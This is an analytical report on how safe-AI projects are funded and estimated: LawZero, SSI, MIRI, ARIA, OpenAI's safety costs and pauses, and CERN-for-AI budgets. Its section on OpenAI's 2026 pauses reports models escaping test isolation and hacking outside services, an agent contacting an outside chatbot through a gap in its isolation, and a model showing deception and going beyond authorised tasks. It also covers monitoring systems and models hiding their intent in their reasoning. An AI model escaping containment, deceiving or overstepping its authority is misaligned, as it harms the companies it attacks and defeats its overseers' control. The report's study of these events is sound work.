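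LawZero raised money quickly. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reports US$30 million at the launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by August. Be Giant's figure of $40 million for the launch is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) announced a declaration on AI that the two countries signed in February 2026. According to the AI Governance Tracker, the declaration named LawZero as an example of the research they wanted to support. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that the Canadian government promised help before LawZero could say how much it wanted. The commitment of up to C$300 million followed in September, fifteen months after the launch.

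That is about US$225 million at the exchange rate implied by the launch figures, more than six times the total gifts LawZero had reported by August 2025. The commitment is for "up to" that amount, with no guaranteed minimum, so it is not yet income.

The project's politics resemble those of the Webb telescope, whose supporters pointed to jobs in 27 states. Germany gets an office in Berlin, and Canada gets computing run by Canadian companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the project for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Such motives help secure a budget, but they may not last as long as the research. A government that wants national AI capacity also has other ways to buy it.

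Riehl reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. But if the whole C$300 million arrives, two governments will have supplied more than 85 per cent of its known funding. A long agreement with fixed payments, like CERN's, would protect LawZero from that pressure better than its non-profit status does.

LawZero's main result so far is the mathematical framework of July 2026, presented as a safety case for the design. Other researchers can usefully check it for mistakes, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a system that meets its assumptions. The working products planned for 2027 will be the first real test of that, and customers will be able to count their false alarms.

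### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI announced that its only goal and product was a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would insulate it from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to improve its AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

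Investors accepted these terms. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) records that the company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that it raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, announced an investment but did not disclose the amount. Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that it was $5 billion. These add up to $8 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a total of more than $7 billion. SSI has about 50 staff, so it has raised roughly $150 million per employee.

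Nvidia had commercial reasons to invest. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) says that SSI will probably return the money to Nvidia by buying its processors. If so, the investment is closer to a supply of computing than to unrestricted cash. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's forecast that it will have ten times as much computing within a year.

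SSI has published no results from its funding. In August 2026 one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said that the company's first language model would appear within days. None had appeared by 25 November, and FutureSearch cut from 38 to 3 per cent its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026. It puts the chance of complete silence until the end of 2028 at 40 per cent.

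SSI's plan to go straight to superintelligence has become less firm. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether that was still the plan, and he answered "Maybe." He still liked being outside the daily competition, which he said forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the research might take a long time, and he had come to think that people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it. Even if SSI kept to the original plan, he said, it would release the result gradually.

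Patel offered a stronger reason to release early. He could think of no other field in which engineers made a product safe mainly by thinking about it. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, found faults and fixed them. This is an old argument for building and checking in rounds, and its known weakness is that it assumes the early faults are survivable. That assumption seems reasonable for the weak systems SSI could release first.

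Investors may push in the same direction for other reasons, even when a company is insulated from customers. Globes reports that some of Sutskever's investors are thought to be pressing him for progress towards a product.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm who has invested in SSI, who runs it and what it promised. They can't tell from public evidence whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities, because it has published neither a measure of safety nor a system to test. In his interview, Sutskever described aims rather than results. He would like to see an AI that cares about all sentient life, and he would like to limit the power of the strongest systems, though he was not sure how to do this. He also said that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of AI he has in mind.

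Nvidia saw more than the public has, and describes "rare access" to closely guarded research on AI that is both powerful and "robustly aligned" (NVIDIA, 2026). This is some evidence that the research exists and impressed a technically competent company, but it is weak evidence of safety because Nvidia is an investor and a supplier and did not publish what it examined.

Secrecy can be sensible if publication would help careless rivals. But SSI let Nvidia see its research during a visit without publishing it, so it could give independent safety reviewers the same access. The other three projects are easier to judge because LawZero has published its mathematics, ARIA plans to release its tools as open source, and MIRI told its donors that its technical programme had ended.

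### The sums beside a frontier developer's

OpenAI's plans give an idea of what a leading developer spends. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for data centres with a capacity of at least 10 gigawatts. NVIDIA (2025) intended to invest up to $100 billion, in steps, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt into use. If OpenAI added one gigawatt a year, that would be $10 billion a year from a single investor:

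| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's planned investment per gigawatt at OpenAI | $10 billion |
| Everything SSI has raised | $7 to 8 billion |
| The most LawZero can receive from Canada and Germany | $225 million |
| The whole Safeguarded AI programme | $80 million |
| MIRI's expected budget for 2026 | $8 million |

A letter of intent is not binding, and the pace of one gigawatt a year is only an illustration. OpenAI also has income from customers and other investors, so at that pace it would probably spend more than $10 billion a year.

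How much the gap matters depends on what each project is trying to build. LawZero and ARIA want to check other people's AI, and a good checker may cost far less than the system it checks. SSI wants to build the most powerful system itself. FutureSearch expects SSI to have about 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, a fortieth of OpenAI's planned total. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records Sutskever's view that new ideas now matter more than size. He may be right, but eight months later he described his research as "worthy of scaling up" and accepted funding from Nvidia to do so.

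### Funding, completion and survival

Some funders will pay for a safe AI project. Two governments have promised money to one, a third has paid for another, and investors have put billions into SSI. These cases do not show that funding is easy to get, because projects that fail to raise money seldom leave a record. Bengio and Sutskever are also two of the best-known scientists in the field, and few other founders could raise $1 billion within three months of starting, as SSI did. The amounts also suggest that funders give more when they get a stake in the result. SSI has raised about 30 times as much as LawZero could have if all its public money arrives, and SSI's investors would own part of a superintelligence if it built one.

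None of the four projects has produced the system it set out to build. LawZero and SSI are still at work and have had less than three years each. MIRI gave up because it ran out of promising ideas, and ARIA changed its goal because it concluded that commercial progress had removed the reason for part of its plan. Neither did so for lack of money, and it is not clear that more funding would have saved either original plan. Statistics on overruns would miss both cases, because MIRI never had a construction budget to exceed and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme may well finish on time and on budget with a different product.

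The organisations have lasted better than their plans. MIRI is 26 years old and has more money than ever, because its donors kept funding it when it moved to a new kind of work. SSI survived the loss of its first chief executive, Gross, who left for Meta in June 2025, and turned down a reported offer from Meta to buy the company. A safe AI project can lose its independence through a sale because its staff and research are valuable to less careful rivals. CERN and the Webb telescope never faced this risk.

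None of the four projects has a safe system to keep in operation. ARIA's original schedule provided for maintenance: the non-profit that won the £18 million was to take over the programme's software in the autumn of 2027 and find its own long-term funding. However, that organisation will not exist. Open-source release lets anyone maintain the tools but does not require it, so ARIA will need another owner for them if they are to outlast the programme.

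## What commercial AI companies have paid for safety

Commercial developers have money to spend on safety, but it is uncertain whether they will keep spending it while rivals are close behind. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 published an estimate of what its monitoring costs and twice paused some of its training.

### From lost ability to running costs

Safety training used to make models noticeably worse at some tasks. When OpenAI retrained GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the model became less accurate at translating from French and on tests of reading and common sense. Mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced these losses, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that similar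 training at Anthropic lowered small models' scores on many tests, but that models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This loss of performance has therefore probably shrunk as models have grown.

Developers now also pay to check models while they run. Anthropic filters conversations with classifiers, which are AI programs that look for dangerous requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the filters required 23.7 per cent more computing and refused an additional 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reported reducing the extra computing to about 1 per cent and the refusals to 0.05 per cent. Most of the saving came from a first check that needs little computing. It uses the model's internal activity to pick out suspicious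 conversations and sends only those to a larger classifier. For a service that costs $1 billion a year to run, the filters would have cost $237 million a year at the old rate and about $10 million at the new one.

OpenAI monitors its research models in similar stages, with a much larger overhead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

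Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, $4 billion of it on running models, and monitors half of that work. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of the work it covers, it costs $400 million, or 4 per cent of the computing budget. This is nearly twice the most that LawZero can receive from Canada and Germany. Monitoring a tenth of the models' work would cost $80 million, and monitoring all of it would cost $800 million. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with OpenAI's real figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors.

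OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers. But monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve those customers, and by September OpenAI was short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of the new Astra model led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Monitoring makes any such shortage worse, although it did not cause this one.

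### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to find out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The pledge left out any chips OpenAI acquired later, which makes it smaller than it sounds. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of its 2023 total is 2.5 per cent of its 2026 total.

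*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 per cent. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year programme. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

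OpenAI moved some of the work to other teams, but it never published figures showing whether its total spending on alignment fell. A company can easily break a pledge like this without outsiders noticing, because they don't know how much computing power it has or who uses it.

In April 2025 OpenAI made some of its safety standards explicitly conditional on its rivals' behaviour. Its revised framework, as Fortune (2025) reports, said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under such a clause, a company that releases a system without adequate safeguards could lead a more careful company to lower its own standards.

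### What OpenAI held back in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) says OpenAI did not name. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

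OpenAI slowed down in several ways over the next few months:

| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
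| GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its engineers had to examine each training job separately and move many to more isolated computers. Before July, the company had not monitored all the training in which its models used tools. It was therefore redesigning a research system already in use, which is expensive for the same reason that changing a half-built nuclear plant is.

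If a group of data centres costs $10 billion a year, leaving it idle for 11 days wastes about $300 million. OpenAI probably lost less than this, because smaller training jobs continued in August and a company short of chips can use idle ones to serve customers. It also kept releasing products. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, after it had paused training again.

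The September pause followed another failure of containment, in which an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work until two and a half hours had passed. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, the response took about five times as long as the company expected.

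OpenAI has since built a control system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This removes a technical delay, but staff still have to decide to give the order, and that decision may have been the slow part in September.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) also mentions that it had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

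GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor, and observers expected it to be much better at working without human help. Persistence is a large part of what customers want from an AI agent, so the safety tax fell on the main selling point. But OpenAI had a replacement on sale in November, so the decision set the company back a month or two. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

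This evidence counts against the strongest version of the feasibility objection, that no developer will slow down alone. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic had argued, days before OpenAI's August announcement, that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic has made some sacrifices too. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable hacking model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager calling that release "deliberately more conservative".

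OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year, and both came after its models had broken out of their isolation. A company whose AI hacks other companies has selfish reasons to stop and repair its systems. Nobody knows yet whether a developer would accept a year's delay, or pay for precautions against a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but expected how long it lasted to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

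### Why spending does not establish safety

A less expensive safeguard can protect better than a more expensive one. The newer version of Anthropic's filters uses a small fraction of the computing that the older version used, and Anthropic found that it also resisted attacks better.

High spending can also be a sign of trouble. OpenAI tightened its security after July because its earlier measures had failed, and a model still reached the internet in September. The company could also spend the same 20 per cent in future and detect less, because its monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's own research found that training a model not to reveal bad intentions in this reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent".

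A safety case would be better evidence than a budget, because a company has to explain in it why its safety measures are sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

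Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, one of the most detailed so far, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

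If the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens with each more capable model, even if the safety budget grows. This may already be happening. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research.

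METR's independence is open to question. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, although it did neither. For the November review, METR had far more access, including extensive unpublished data, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they make its criticism of Anthropic more credible, since a friendly reviewer is more likely to err towards praise.

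### Making every developer pay

A developer that spends 20 per cent more than its rivals on the same work gets about 17 per cent less done on the same budget. If every developer has to spend the extra 20 per cent, none falls behind, which is why many people in the industry now ask for common rules.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments and companies would need some way to measure progress and check compliance before they could agree to slow down together. The letter addresses that need without itself requiring anyone to give anything up.

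Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The law would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

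With two such models a year, the waits would total 120 to 180 days, several times as long as OpenAI's pauses. Other work could continue in the meantime, so development would slow by less than that. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that a developer should instead take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard. A fixed wait is easier to enforce, but it may be too long or too short, depending on how dangerous the model is.

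David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fixed costs do favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one, so a new competitor might never start. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. Lawmakers could also reduce large companies' advantage by paying for the evaluators with public money or exempting weaker models.

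Foreign developers that the law doesn't cover are a harder problem. One that was three months behind might catch up during a single 90-day wait. American companies would then have the same reason as before to resist waiting, which is why the employees ask for an international effort in their letter.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards work before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. The proposal does not specify the first limit or what evidence would satisfy the check. Companies can easily support a rule at that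 stage because nobody knows yet what complying would require.

### Whether the money will last

Most of these safety budgets depend on investors. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure, so until then it needs outside money to pay for its operations, including monitoring.

That money began to look less certain in late 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November and closed about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November. Falling share prices don't reduce a company's existing cash, but they make it harder to raise more, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to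 sell shares to the public.

Borrowing adds to the danger. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, as may have happened with Nvidia and Safe Superintelligence. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank warned that trouble in one part of the system could therefore spread to others.

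A downturn could reduce safety spending by a much larger percentage than it reduces a company's total budget. A developer might have a budget of $10 billion, of which $6 billion goes on data centre contracts that it cannot cancel. The other $4 billion includes $400 million for safety. If the total budget falls by 20 per cent, the developer has to cut the whole $2 billion from that $4 billion. Even if managers cut safety by no more than the rest of the $4 billion, safety spending halves to $200 million.

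Some safety spending would fall harmlessly. Spending on monitoring, for example, is proportional to the work it covers, so a company that trains fewer models needs less of it. Long-term alignment research is more exposed to cuts, because it brings in no revenue and a company can postpone it without breaking anything that customers use. Managers' choices would matter a great deal, as they did at DARPA in 1986, when some programmes lost far more than others. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team chips even during a boom, which is a bad sign.

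A downturn could also reduce the pressure on developers to race. If every developer had to postpone its largest training runs, safety researchers would have more time to study existing models before more capable ones replaced them. A company could spend an extra month on tests with less fear that a rival would overtake it. Chips and researchers might become cheaper, which would help independent projects such as LawZero, although donors whose wealth is in technology shares would have less to give.

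This relief would be uneven, because a company with large profits from another business, such as Google, could keep training while OpenAI and Anthropic cut back. The weaker companies might then test their models less and release them sooner to bring in money. A mild slump that hurt only some developers could therefore make the race more dangerous, while a severe one that stopped everyone's largest projects would probably slow it down.

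## How cost and feasibility estimates for AI projects are made

Before a safe AI project is funded, somebody has to estimate what it will cost and whether it can work. Estimators can rely on personal judgement, extend a past trend, add up the prices of the parts, or start from the results of similar projects. Some estimates for AI are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Personal judgement

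In March 1999, the year before he co-founded the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a mailing list that his AI project might succeed as early as 2006. He considered 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself to a superhuman level. He was in a hurry because he feared that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would lead to a catastrophic war before 2015. Another list member, den Otter (1999), replied in *Re* that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger from nanotechnology and underestimated the danger from superhuman minds.

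In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected dangerous nanotechnology around 2010 and AI, at the pace of the time, around 2020. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI, and preferred 2005. He admitted that this was not the most likely date. Such a deadline is based on when a project must finish to be useful, and is no evidence that the work will be done by then.

Yudkowsky's cost estimate was careful in form. He gave a minimum, a best guess and a maximum, and concluded that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He also wanted some slack, and considered a plan solid if it needed half of people's maximum effort and precarious if it needed 90 per cent. This slack allowed for staff working less hard than hoped, but he allowed much less for the possibility that his technical ideas were wrong, because he thought the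 ones he already had would be enough.

After the institute was founded, Yudkowsky came to think a small private team might do what he had expected to require a whole industry. The institute expected its AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. The nanotechnology war did not happen, and the institute gave up its technical programme around 2022 without having built the AI. Yudkowsky has since disowned what he wrote before 2002.

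Published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have ranged over many decades, and experts' predictions have looked no different from other people's. A likely reason is lack of practice. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait that long to check one prediction.

### Extending a trend

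Extrapolation at least starts from measurements. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs for up to 45 models in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. In one method, they spread the price of the chips over their working life, charged each training run for the share it used, and added the cost of electricity. Costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and at that rate training the largest models would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

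Costs have since grown at about the bottom of that range. Poleg uses Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* to show that by July 2026 the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Growing tenfold in three years and four months means doubling about every year. If the most expensive run had cost $400 million by July, the record would pass $1 billion late in 2027 at that rate, so the forecast may still be right.

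Small differences in the growth rate greatly change cost estimates over longer periods. If a frontier training run costs $100 million now, one in five years will cost $3.2 billion if costs double every year and $24 billion if they triple.

A project that can stay a few years behind the frontier needs much less money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If training costs grow 2.5-fold a year, the price of a given amount of computing halves every year, and a $400 million training run would cost $50 million to repeat three years later.

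These figures cover only the final training run, so they are much lower than a laboratory's full budget. Developers spend far more on experiments and on serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $400 million training run would be about 1 per cent of such spending over a year.

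METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, extrapolates abilities instead of costs. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in 21 months. If the true doubling time is four months, it would grow to 38 hours, nearly a working week, over the same period.

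Four or five frontier models in a row surprised David Dalrymple at ARIA, and METR's measurements of them all exceeded expectations. If a forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, five models in a row will all exceed it only one time in 32. Successive models resemble each other, so such a run is more likely than that, but a forecaster should probably suspect that the forecast is too low well before the fifth surprise. A project that depends on other people's AI could write down the ability it expects at each date and review its plan as soon as the measurements differ.

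Neither trend measures progress towards a safe design. Researchers can count chips and measure how long tasks take, but they have no comparable series of measurements of how much of the safety problem remains.

### Adding up the parts

The best-documented budget for a large public AI laboratory is a bottom-up estimate from a Brussels think tank. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed that the EU spend €30 to 35 billion over three years on a laboratory for trustworthy AI. They listed its main costs:

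| Item | Calculation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia "superchips" at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% on top of the price of the chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips 80% in use | €1.5 billion |
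| Other operating costs | A round sum | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.5 billion |

Such a list is useful because anybody can check it. The stated assumptions give about €0.9 billion for energy, not the listed €1.5 billion, and at least €5.6 billion for the connections, not €5 billion. These two differences almost cancel out in the total.

The power estimate was probably a more serious mistake. Each superchip contains two AI chips and, on Nvidia's specifications, does about five times as many calculations a second as an H100, an older chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of computing power. The 200,000 superchips would therefore equal about a million H100s. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses similar chips, would reach that level in November 2026, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at about 824 megawatts.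 At €14 million a megawatt, buildings for that much power would cost about €11.5 billion. That is €5 billion more than budgeted, enough on its own to take the total above €35 billion.

The list also has no reserve for unexpected costs, although the top of the €30 to 35 billion range is 11 per cent above the itemised total. It has no separate line for safety testing, and it covers only three years, after which the laboratory would need newer chips to keep up.

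### How much computing power rivals were using

Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips because they thought this would make the laboratory competitive with leading companies by 2026. They expected OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI to have campuses of 100,000 each by 2025 and much larger ones later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the companies' laboratories were using at the end of 2025:

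| Laboratory | Computing power in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| "CERN for AI", as planned | About 1 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

The companies' figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Still, the assumption was a good one for 2025. If every chip had arrived by then, the laboratory would have had about as much computing power as Meta and more than half as much as OpenAI.

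It was much worse for 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The European plan's whole budget, including salaries, is €10.5 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic now spends on computing in three months. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion.

A delay would have made the estimate obsolete even sooner. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold in the two years that a group of governments could easily take to agree on a budget and a site.

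Like Yudkowsky's target date, the number of chips was based on the competition rather than on what the work required. Juijn and colleagues proposed that Europe run between three and ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees, rather than copy the American companies. They argued that whichever approach worked would need a lot of computing. That may be true, but it does not show that any of them needs 200,000 superchips, and one might need far fewer.

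### What the proposals have led to

The idea quickly gained political support. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called in her 2024 programme for a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then worked out how such an institution might operate. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as at DARPA, and the laboratory would also have its own researchers. The EU, member countries and companies would fund the institution, which would also earn some income from licences and renting out computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues kept the estimate of €30 to 35 billion, but argued that recent advances meant progress depended less on having the most money.

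In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which she likened to a CERN for AI. These are large computing centres for companies and researchers, so they would supply most of what the budget's first three lines cover, but not the laboratory. EFAI, launched in December 2026, is a laboratory, but its initial funding of a little over €1 billion is about 3 per cent of the proposed sum, and its announced purpose is European independence.

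The label has become a problem because it covers incompatible plans. Juijn and colleagues found proposals costing between €25 billion and €110 billion. One laboratory cannot publish everything, as CERN's physicists do, and also keep dangerous models secret. A network with computers in every member country would spread the benefits, but Juijn and colleagues think it would train large models too inefficiently. An institution meant to help European companies catch up will want to release products quickly, while one meant to make AI safe may need to hold them back.

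Politicians can all support "a CERN for AI" while disagreeing about all of these choices. That helps at the start, but the disagreements return when somebody has to write the budget. A funder should therefore ask which plan an estimate is for before asking whether it is accurate.

### Adding past overruns to the budget

In reference class forecasting, the estimator picks a class of similar past projects, looks up how their final costs compared with their budgets, and adjusts the new project's budget to match. The method ignores most of the details in the new project's plan.

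Take the upper figure of €35 billion. In Oxford's data, 18 per cent of IT projects went more than 50 per cent over budget, and their average overrun was about 450 per cent, so they cost 5.5 times their budgets. If the other 82 per cent cost exactly what they should, the expected cost is

0.82 × €35 billion + 0.18 × 5.5 × €35 billion ≈ €63 billion

Other classes give very different answers:

| Reference class | Mean overrun | Expected cost of a €35 billion laboratory |
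|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | €35 billion |
| Aerospace | 60% | €56 billion |
| IT, as calculated above | 81% | €63 billion |
| Nuclear power | 120% | €77 billion |

The choice of class therefore changes the result by more than the whole original budget. No AI laboratory of this size has been finished, so the forecasts can't be tested against one.

An expected cost can also mislead a funder who treats it as a likely cost. In the simplified IT example, the laboratory costs either €35 billion or €193 billion. A funder who sets aside the expected €63 billion has €28 billion too much in the good case and is €130 billion short in the bad one.

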